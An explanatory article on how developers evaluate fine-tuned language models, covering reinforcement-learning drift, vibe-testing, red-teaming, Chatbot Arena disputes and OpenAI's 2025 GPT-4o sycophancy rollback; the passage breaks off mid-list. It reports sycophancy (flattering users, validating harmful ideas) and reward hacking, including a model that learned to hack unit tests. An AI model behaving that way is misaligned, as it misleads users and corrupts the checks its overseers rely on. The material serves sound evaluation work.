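# Manual probing and systematic evaluation of fine-tuned language models

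## What does it mean to check a tuned model by hand or by system?

A language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Its developers train it in stages, and the later stages, called post-training or tuning, determine much of how it responds, including how readily it agrees with people, which requests it refuses, and whether it admits to not knowing something. Tuning also has side effects, so developers check each new version. They can do this by hand, with people talking to the model and judging its answers, or by system, with a fixed procedure that runs many prompts (inputs to the model) and scores the answers. Large developers do both, and the results sometimes conflict.

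### How tuning changes behaviour

Developers first pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad information but no settled way of behaving as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning gives it a first version of that behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's base model on a broad set of ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models.

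Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers to a prompt, software rates them using reward signals, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some signals are based on something checkable, such as whether a sum is correct or a program runs. Others are based on human preference. For these, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. OpenAI combines many signals (correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer) and says that their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

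Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a text to imitate. Reinforcement learning only scores whatever the model happened to write, and this is how it can move behaviour that nobody meant to touch. If high-scoring answers share some trait more often than low-scoring ones, training strengthens the trait, whether or not anyone had it in mind. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for an idealised form of the training, in which

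$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is how strongly training favors reward. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose 20% of answers have a certain trait, and those answers score one point higher than the rest. The trait's share rises to about 40% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 65% with $\beta = 2$. A trait that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.3% with $\beta = 1$. Real training only approximates the formula, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, but the direction of the drift does not depend on the details of this example.

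OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless real case. The company had used a reward signal to train its models in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it later audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instruction, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that instruction. One likely route is that developers reuse model-written answers in later fine-tuning. OpenAI found many goblins in the fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5.

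Sycophancy, one unwanted result of tuning, is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user even when this makes its answer less accurate or works against the user's interest. For example, a user writes that 17 boxes of 6 bottles make 112 bottles, and the model confirms it, though the correct total is 102. To see whether reward models encourage sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief or disputes the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more frequent, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the prompts where correcting answers scored higher, the same procedure reduced sycophancy.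 Reinforcement learning can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers it rewards. It evidently increased sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for that reason within days in April 2025.

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned during reinforcement learning to hack unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, because agreeing with users reliably earns a high score whether or not they are right. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem back to the preferences of human raters, which a reward model may reproduce quite faithfully. That would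 make sycophancy harder to catch, since the people who check the finished model may share those preferences.

### One fault under several kinds of check

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates its chatbot. When users asked the old version for references on an obscure subject, it often said it had none. The new version always gives references, but a number of the papers do not exist. This may have happened because raters preferred answers with references and seldom looked them up.

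In *hands-on probing*, a person converses with the model, chooses each prompt based on the last answer, and judges the result. Developers also call it a spot check or vibe check; at OpenAI, experienced model designers do it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines "vibe-testing" as testing in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. In the invented case, a tester might ask for three papers on the drainage of a small rural parish, fail to find the second in a library catalogue, and press the model about it. She then tries a famous subject and gets real papers. Within ten minutes she knows that the fault exists and has a fair guess at when it appears. But she finds it only because she checks the catalogue. A made-up reference reads as well as a real one, and a tester who goes by feel will probably find the new version more helpful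 than the old.

*Red-teaming* is probing, by people or software, that is meant to make the model misbehave. A red-teamer would demand ten peer-reviewed papers for a claim that has none, and keep demanding them if the model refused. This exposes the fault faster than friendly conversation does, but under pressure that few users apply. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Stopping there is sensible when the goal is to find flaws, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

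A *test suite* is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way on every model. A published one is called a benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the usual terms. A task is one test with a defined input and a criterion of success. A trial is one attempt at a task, and testers run several per task because a model's output varies from run to run. The grader is whatever scores the output. Here the suite might hold 400 requests for references on obscure subjects, and the grader might be a short program that looks up each title in a bibliographic database. The test would produce a rate, which the developer could compare with the old version's. But this works only if somebody thought to test references. The update passes if the suite has no such prompts, or only prompts about famous subjects. It even scores better than the old version if the grader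 merely counts references. And if every prompt concerns a subject without literature, a model that refuses all requests for references gets full marks, which is why Anthropic advises testing both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not.

The program in that suite can confirm that a paper exists but cannot easily confirm that it supports the claim, so developers use a *model grader*, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Given the text of the cited papers, a model grader can flag unsupported claims in thousands of answers. Without that text, it cannot reliably check the claims, like the tester who skipped the catalogue. Anthropic recommends calibrating such graders against human experts and letting them return "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide.

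In an *A/B test*, a small share of real users gets the new model, and the developer compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The prompts are as realistic as possible, but most users of the example chatbot will see a helpful answer with references and move on, so the update may well win even if some of the papers don't exist. A few users will look up a paper and vote the answer down, but Anthropic observes that users rarely explain their votes, and a handful of unexplained complaints barely changes an average. The test measures whether people liked the answers, so the developer would learn that papers were made up only if someone checked the logged answers against a catalogue.

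### Fixed or adaptive, impression or rule

These checks differ by degree in how the prompts are chosen and how the answers are judged. A developer can fix all the prompts before the model has answered anything, or a tester can choose each one in response to the model. The verdict can rest on an impression or on a stated rule that somebody else could apply with much the same result. Human annotators can apply such a rule by scoring answers against written criteria. A model grader can also apply one, but it may score the same answer differently on a second run.

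| | Verdict by impression | Verdict by stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts fixed beforehand** | A tester's own list of favourite questions, read by eye | Test suite or benchmark; red-teaming with a stored set of attacks |
| **Prompts chosen in response to the model** | Hands-on probing; open-ended red-teaming by experts | Red-teaming in conversation, with annotators or a model grader scoring by written criteria |

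Fixed prompts make two versions of a model comparable, but they cover only what the test suite's makers anticipated. A tester who adapts the prompts can follow up on a surprise, but the two versions then face different questions. An A/B test doesn't fit well in any cell of the table, because users choose their prompts freely, many of them in reply to the model, and react by impression, while the company adds up the reactions by a rule.

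Red-teaming appears in three of the four cells, which explains some of the disagreement about what it can prove. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, call it a "big-tent idea" and find that its precise meaning is unsettled. Its aims also vary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports mandates ranging from finding any harmful behaviour to assessing one specific risk, and adds that companies often keep the details private. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming for social harms, describes it as an adaptive method that complements static benchmarks and can be carried out by people, software or both. Microsoft's red team draws the same contrast with benchmarks in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), arguing that they measure harms already defined, whereas red teams explore unfamiliar harms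 and build new probes for them.

Much of what is now called red-teaming looks different. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, include CySecBench, a closed set of prompts about computer attacks with repeatable scoring, which is effectively a test suite. They also describe ASTRAL, in which software composes new prompts to cover a planned range of risks and a language model judges the answers. ASTRAL lies somewhere in the middle of the first scale because its prompts are new but follow a plan. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that such automated approaches make red-teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarking, and quotes Anthropic's view of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede automated, quantitative tests. Microsoft's contrast therefore applies to exploration by experts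 but not to a stored set of attacks. An attack that an expert finds in conversation can also become an item in a test suite once a colleague writes it down with a scoring rule.

Two newer methods combine the parts in other ways. In an automated audit, one model holds many exploratory conversations with the model under test, and a model grader scores them. Deployment simulation replays the openings of real past conversations to a new model.

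### Whether, how often, and whether it has changed

A check can show whether a behaviour exists, how often it occurs, and whether it has changed since the last version. One confirmed case is enough to show that the behaviour exists, so the tester with her library catalogue needed only one missing paper. If she had found none after an afternoon of probing, the behaviour could still exist, because she may have asked about the wrong subjects.

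How often a model misbehaves depends on which answers are counted, and the resulting figures are easy to confuse. Suppose 60 of the 400 answers in the invented suite contain a non-existent paper, a rate of 15%. A red team that presses the model repeatedly succeeds in 70% of its attempts. This is the *attack success rate*, the share of red-teaming attempts that draw out the behaviour sought. Now suppose that in real use one reply in 200 answers a request for references, that a tenth of those requests concern obscure subjects, and that the model invents papers only in reply to that tenth, at the same 15% rate as in the suite. The *prevalence*, the share of replies in real use that show the misbehaviour, is then 0.0075%, or 75 per million. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things and can't be used interchangeably. To work out the prevalence, a developer has to know what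 users actually ask.

Showing that a model has changed is in one respect easier than measuring how often it fails. If the same 400 prompts gave 12 bad answers with the old version and 60 with the new one, the rate has risen from 3% to 15%, and that comparison is valid even if the prompts don't resemble real requests. A grader that misses a third of the invented papers in both versions gets both rates wrong but the direction of change right. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version's inventions are more plausible and the grader therefore misses more of them. Anthropic keeps separate test suites for detecting changes, which it calls regression tests. They contain tasks the system already handles, so the pass rate should be near 100%, and a drop means that something broke.

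OpenAI's investigation of goblin mentions in its models' replies addressed all three questions, roughly in that order. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures measured change; a word's use can nearly triple and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the prevalence alarming at the time. The rise was bigger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. This led OpenAI to the reward signal. By then GPT-5.5 was already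 in training, and employees who tried it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, noticed the goblin mentions at once.

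## How do people probe a model by hand, and can their impressions be pooled?

Hands-on probing seldom leaves a record. A person tries a few prompts, forms an opinion, and decides whether to keep using the model. Developers organise some of this probing among their own staff, as OpenAI does with its expert testers and Anthropic has done in a company-wide exercise. But much of it is done by people outside these companies who are choosing a tool for their work. Itzhak and colleagues studied what these people do and whether software could imitate it. Voting websites combine many people's impressions into a ranking.

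### Testing by feel, as people describe it

Itzhak and colleagues first surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through posts on X and Reddit, nearly all AI specialists or other technical people. Of these, 82% had tested a model with their own prompts, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. People who answer a post about testing AI models are probably more interested in testing than most, so neither figure is an estimate for users in general.

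The answers about method are more useful. Respondents most commonly tried tasks from their own work or compared two models' answers side by side. Some also reran a prompt to check whether the answer was stable, or kept a few favourite prompts for every new model. When judging answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% whether the answer fitted the way they work. Testing by feel therefore relies less on pure impression than its name suggests, at least among these technical respondents.

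The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They picked these for concrete detail and variety, so the collection can't show how common any habit is. Two language models pulled out the passages in which a reviewer tried something specific, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. (A footnote admits that they chose those two models by vibe-testing.)

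They used both sources to list what vibe-testers vary. The seven input dimensions include the type of task, its real-world setting, the intended audience, and how much the prompt leaves unspecified. The eleven output dimensions include correctness, clarity, tone, mental effort for the reader, fit with the user's work, and how human the answer feels.

One of their examples comes from the website Tom's Guide, where a reviewer asked two models for an explanation that used cooking and suited readers without a technical background. On the input side, this sets a context (cooking), an audience (laypeople) and a moderate difficulty (explaining a concept, not retrieving a fact). On the output side, the reviewer compared the two answers, and Itzhak and colleagues sort the reviewer's descriptions into dimensions. "Highly intuitive" counts as clarity and "detailed, methodical" as tone. They file "familiar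 and accessible" under fit with the reviewer's work, though it could as easily count as clarity, so the scheme leaves room for interpretation. Another tester might demand exactly three analogies, or leave out the audience to see whether the model asks about it. Two testers could also send the same prompt, find both answers correct, and still prefer different ones.

### Software that imitates a vibe test

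To study this at scale, Itzhak and colleagues built a program that makes both adaptations. A language model turns a short description of a user into a profile of what the user would ask for and which qualities matter in an answer. A language model then rewrites standard programming problems as that user might put them, without changing the task. Two models answer, and model graders compare the answers from the user's point of view, one quality at a time. If only one answer passes the problem's unit tests, it wins. Otherwise, the winner depends on the graders' comparisons, with each quality weighted from 1 to 5.

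For the main experiment, the researchers invented four users, from a beginner who wants well-explained code to an advanced developer who wants concise solutions. They took 100 problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and ran each in its original wording, in personalised versions, and in neutral rewrites that added nothing about the user. Each row below gives the win rate of the first model named, which is the larger or newer of the two, with the original prompts and then with the personalised ones.

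| Win rate of | Beginner | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1**, against GPT-OSS-20B | 3% → 77% | 1% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 91% → 58% |
| **GPT-5.1**, against GPT-4o | 9% → 94% | 16% → 77% | 63% → 97% | 88% → 82% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro**, against Gemma 3 4B | 48% → 93% | 53% → 90% | 48% → 97% | 66% → 70% |
| **Qwen3-32B**, against Qwen3-14B | 54% → 54% | 62% → 67% | 53% → 62% | 38% → 54% |

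The beginner's graders chose GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, over GPT-5.1 in about 97% of comparisons with the original prompts, but chose GPT-5.1 in 77% with personalised prompts. The preferred model changed in seven of the sixteen pairings, though two of those had started as near ties. Rewording alone doesn't account for the large shifts, because the neutral rewrites moved no figure by more than eight points and changed the preferred model only once, when Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53% to 45% with the intermediate learner.

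Most of this concerns style. When the researchers counted a tie on every problem that both models had solved, more than 90% of the original-prompt comparisons in the two GPT-5.1 pairings became ties. From reading the answers, they suggest that GPT-5.1 tends to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B tends to explain its solution as a tutor would. The original prompt doesn't indicate that a beginner is asking, so a grader judging on the beginner's behalf prefers the explanation. When the prompt includes a request for an explanation, GPT-5.1 apparently gives one. Even adding a word or two, such as asking for "a simple function" instead of "a function", raised GPT-5.1's win rate with the beginner from 3% to 16%.

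But the graders were language models, not beginners, and all three (GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B) were also among the models being compared. Model graders have biases, including a tendency to favour their own output. When the researchers excluded each grader from comparisons involving its own answers, the beginner's result still reversed in favour of GPT-5.1 over GPT-OSS-20B, with GPT-5.1's win rate rising from 7% to 72%. For the advanced developer, however, the exclusion lowered GPT-5.1's win rate with personalised prompts from 58% to 40%, making GPT-OSS-20B the favourite.

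Six graduate students then compared 32 pairs of answers, again on behalf of the invented users. On original prompts they agreed with the model graders 89% of the time, but this rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers had selected comparisons on which at least two graders already agreed. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts. On those, the students agreed with the graders 50% of the time and with each other 40% of the time. They found these answers long and tiring to judge, and Itzhak and colleagues call this part inconclusive. Human judges have therefore not yet confirmed the reversals in the table, which depend on personalised prompts.

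### Turning votes into a ranking

The alternative is to ask many actual users. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, does this in public. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes a typical visit. The visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models labeled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation and then has four choices: prefer A, prefer B, declare a tie, or reject both answers as bad. Only after this vote does the site reveal the models' names.

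Each vote is a small vibe test, since the visitor picks the prompt and judges by whatever seems important. Unlike most vibe tests, it is blind and recorded. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's founding paper, came with a release of 100,000 such votes.

A simple average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likens this use to ranking sports teams, with each language model as a player and each vote as the result of a match. Every player $i$ has a strength $u_i$, and its chance of beating player $j$ is its share of their combined strength:

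$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{u_i}{u_i + u_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad r_i = \log u_i$$

Suppose voters prefer model A to model B in 60 of 100 votes, and B to C in 75 of 100. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B, and B is 3 times as strong as C. So A is 4.5 times as strong as C and should win 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, of votes against it, even though voters have never compared the two. Arena converts these strengths to a scale familiar from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A would be about 70 points above B and 261 above C. If voters later compared A with C and chose A only 70% of the time, no set of strengths would match all three results. The program would then use the strengths that make the full set of votes most probable.

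The method assumes that the models rank in the same order for everyone. Itzhak and colleagues' table gives some reason to doubt this, although its voters were software. On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the beginner's comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and 91% of the advanced developer's. It would win 47% in a crowd split equally between the two kinds of voter, which Bradley-Terry would convert to a rating about 21 points below GPT-OSS-20B's. The two models would look nearly equal, which is wrong for both groups, and a few more developers in the crowd would reverse their order.

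### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined data on two million Arena votes and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the team began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues object mainly to private testing. A provider could enter several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous names, look at the scores, and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

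This practice can raise a score even when all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck, and a provider that publishes the highest of several estimates will tend to publish a lucky one. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated strength of version $k$, and a provider tests $N \geq 2$ versions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

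The inequality doesn't give the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues estimate it with a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten versions, while the discussion that follows gives about 50 points for twenty. They also tested the effect on the real site by entering the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

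The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They objected that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the critics had picked arbitrarily. Their own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. They attributed the difference between the identical model's two scores to ordinary noise, because the margins of error overlapped. They also said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024.

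LMArena is right that a 17-point gap between identical entries can be noise, since each score has a margin of about 20 points. But a provider can exploit that noise by publishing the better of the two scores. The 11 points correspond to winning 51.6% of votes against an equal opponent instead of 50%. That difference hardly matters to anyone choosing a model, but it can matter a good deal for the ranking, where only ten points separated first place from fourth in August 2026.

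New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove gains from real differences between versions. LMArena considers those gains legitimate because the site is helping providers find their best model. That argument works only if the version voters like best is also the best one to use, and Llama 4 suggests it may not be. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site then added the version that Meta had released to the public. According to Surge AI, when asked what time it was, the customised model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, but didn't give the time. Surge AI sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in discrediting free votes.

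The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Providers receive prompts from the contests their models take part in, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the two sides counted different sets of models. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights open, or 38.6% together.

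To see whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test suite made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model grader instead of voters, so the experiment didn't measure a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. This is some evidence that the gain would carry over to Arena, but a correlation across models in general may not hold for a model tuned on Arena data.

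### The ranking in 2026

Arena has since accepted part of the criticism. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had quietly stopped showing to voters, compared with 47 on its official list of retired models. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company records every retired model in a public list. If a provider tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. It also reweights the votes so that models don't gain or lose from appearing more often. Providers may still test several versions in private and withdraw them, and only they see the results. Singh and colleagues had wanted Arena to publish every score and cap the number of private versions, for example at three at a time.

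The company also sells to firms it ranks. When LMArena (2026) announced a $150 million investment in January, it said that its revenue came from paid evaluations for AI laboratories and other businesses, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it worked with. By June its annualized revenue had reached $100 million, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The operators now have a commercial interest in the dispute, as Cohere's researchers do, though none of this shows that the ranking is biased.

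Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), an Iranian news agency's survey of the rankings, reports that Arena's main text ranking on 21 August covered 394 models and drew on more than 7.9 million votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1,508 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,504, Claude Opus 4.7 with 1,502 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 with 1,498. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been in 18th place two days earlier with 1,482. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26 points means that voters would choose GPT-5.6 Sol over the leader about 46% of the time, leaving ties aside. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks beside each position for this reason.

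### What the votes reward

A ranking shows which model voters preferred but not why. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to identify the reasons with software. The researchers wanted to explain why voters on Chatbot Arena liked Meta's Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it did worse on traditional benchmarks.

Their program shows GPT-4o small batches of prompts with both models' answers and asks it to name qualities on which the answers differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other language models then score each pair of answers on each quality, once in each order to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. The program discards qualities on which the graders rarely agree or which barely separate the models. It then searches the pairs it still can't tell apart for further differences and repeats the process.

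Llama was funnier and more conversational than its rivals, used more formatting, and commented less on ethics. Voters generally favoured answers with these traits, but humour and emotion were associated with winning on writing tasks and losing on science and coding, where logical rigour had the most influence.

A simple statistical model using the named qualities correctly identified which language model had written an answer 80% of the time, but it predicted the voter's choice only 61% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A baseline list of ten common qualities written by GPT-4o predicted the votes about as well. VibeCheck was therefore much better at describing the models than at explaining the votes. Dunlap and colleagues caution that even the links it found may not be causal, since an accurate answer, for instance, may also strike people as more engaging.

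They also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of 200 annotators who, in an earlier project, had studied answers by humans and by ChatGPT and identified ten characteristic differences. VibeCheck recovered most of them but missed that ChatGPT may fabricate facts. Its graders had no source other than the texts for checking facts.

Arena voters have the same difficulty. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example it cited, the winning answer misreported what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% reflects the company's own standards, and each vote has four options, which leaves many ways to disagree, so it isn't an error rate. The example is still plausible, since voters probably check facts as rarely as users in an A/B test do.

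More votes don't solve this problem. In an even contest, 1,000 votes determine the win rate to within about 3 percentage points either way, and 100,000 votes to within 0.3, so pooling gives a steadier result than any single tester could. But if most voters like bold type, and this adds 5 percentage points to a model's win rate, more votes only measure that advantage more precisely. More votes wouldn't remove a shared preference for answers that agree with the voter either. Shapira and colleagues' work on reward models suggests that voters may well have this preference, since those models learn from comparisons much like Arena's and often score agreeing answers above correct ones.

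In 2026 Arena began to supplement the votes. According to Mehr News, it added a factuality measure to its text and search rankings by extracting checkable claims from the answers and verifying them. UA.News reports that Arena also added an alignment category, which covers unauthorised actions, false attributions, and false claims to have completed a task. Several OpenAI models lead the category's preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Anthropic's models had taken four of the first six places in the August text ranking.

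## What happened when testers and metrics disagreed over GPT-4o?

Users' votes on Arena only produce a ranking, but OpenAI has used votes to train ChatGPT and to help decide whether to release a new version. Both uses contributed to a failure in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Some of its testers were uneasy about the update, but the test suites and the A/B test had gone well, so OpenAI released it and then had to withdraw it because it made the model sycophantic. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's own account, published on 2 May.

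### How several small changes added up

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. In the April update, OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on answers.

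OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably made this worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

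Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example, using the idealised training formula from the first section with $\beta = 2$, shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model wrongly agrees with the user in 20% of its answers, and the combined reward scores these answers 1 point below the rest. Training then cuts their share to about 3%. Suppose also that each of three changes to the reward raises the score of these answers by 0.4 points. With any one change, they still score lower than the rest, and their share is about 7%. With all three, they score 0.2 points higher than the rest, and their share is about 27%, which is higher than in the base model. A developer who tests the changes one at a time would have to measure this share to see it rise from 3% to 7%, and even then could easily overlook the increase.

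### What the reviewers looked at

OpenAI's offline evaluations, the test suites it runs before any user sees the model, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. None of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on related matters, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't made them part of the launch process. Yet its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

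The safety checks that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested how its models answered people asking about suicide or health, but it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it expected the April update to be fairly subtle. Jessica Hullman, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, calls it naive to separate a model's personality from its safety in this way, when there is already evidence that language models can persuade people of falsehoods. She also allows for hindsight, since it is easier to foresee the harm in a specific piece of dangerous information than in a change of tone.

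When OpenAI had to decide whether to release the update, the offline evaluations "generally looked good" and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. According to OpenAI, the expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave no examples of what the testers had seen, so it isn't clear whether they had noticed the flattery without naming it or disliked something else.

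The company then considered holding back the update on these subjective impressions alone, but launched it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other measures. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. This is fair up to a point, but the warning OpenAI had was vague and did not clearly identify sycophancy.

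### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be complete for paying users later that day.

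Flattery was the most visible problem. In *Introducing the Glazing Score* (2025), Joseph Thacker recalls ChatGPT affirming that users were prophets or gods and exaggerating their IQs. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might base serious life decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good.

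Within two days of the full release, users had exposed a fault that the A/B test had missed. OpenAI doesn't explain in detail why the test missed it, but its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". Users vote on single answers, and someone who enjoys the first compliment may be tired of them by the twentieth. Complaints on social media also contain information that votes lack. For example, a screenshot of ChatGPT calling a terrible idea genius shows what is wrong with the answer, even though the same answer might well have earned a thumbs-up in an A/B test.

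GPT-4o's sycophancy may also have predated the April update. Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's personality. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion*, a newsletter article from the following days, describes a steady trend towards sycophancy that the update amplified, and notes that GPT-4o already differed starkly from OpenAI's o3 before the update. If that is right, the rollback restored a model that had already become more sycophantic. A gradual change is hard to notice for testers who compare each version only with the last one, and hard to detect in an A/B test, which makes the same comparison.

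### Would a sycophancy test have caught it?

Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have tested for sycophancy. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he asks what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem. OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy because it had no test for it, but not every sycophancy test would necessarily have produced an alarming result.

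Thacker and a friend published the Glazing Score, a benchmark for sycophancy, on 30 April, five days after OpenAI completed the rollout, so building a test was evidently not difficult. But they had an advantage over OpenAI's staff, because by then they knew what to look for.

Syco-bench, another public benchmark, shows why the choice of test matters. It has four parts:

- whether the model sides with the user over a friend in an argument;
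- whether its position shifts towards the one the user takes;
- whether it favours an idea more when the user claims it as their own;
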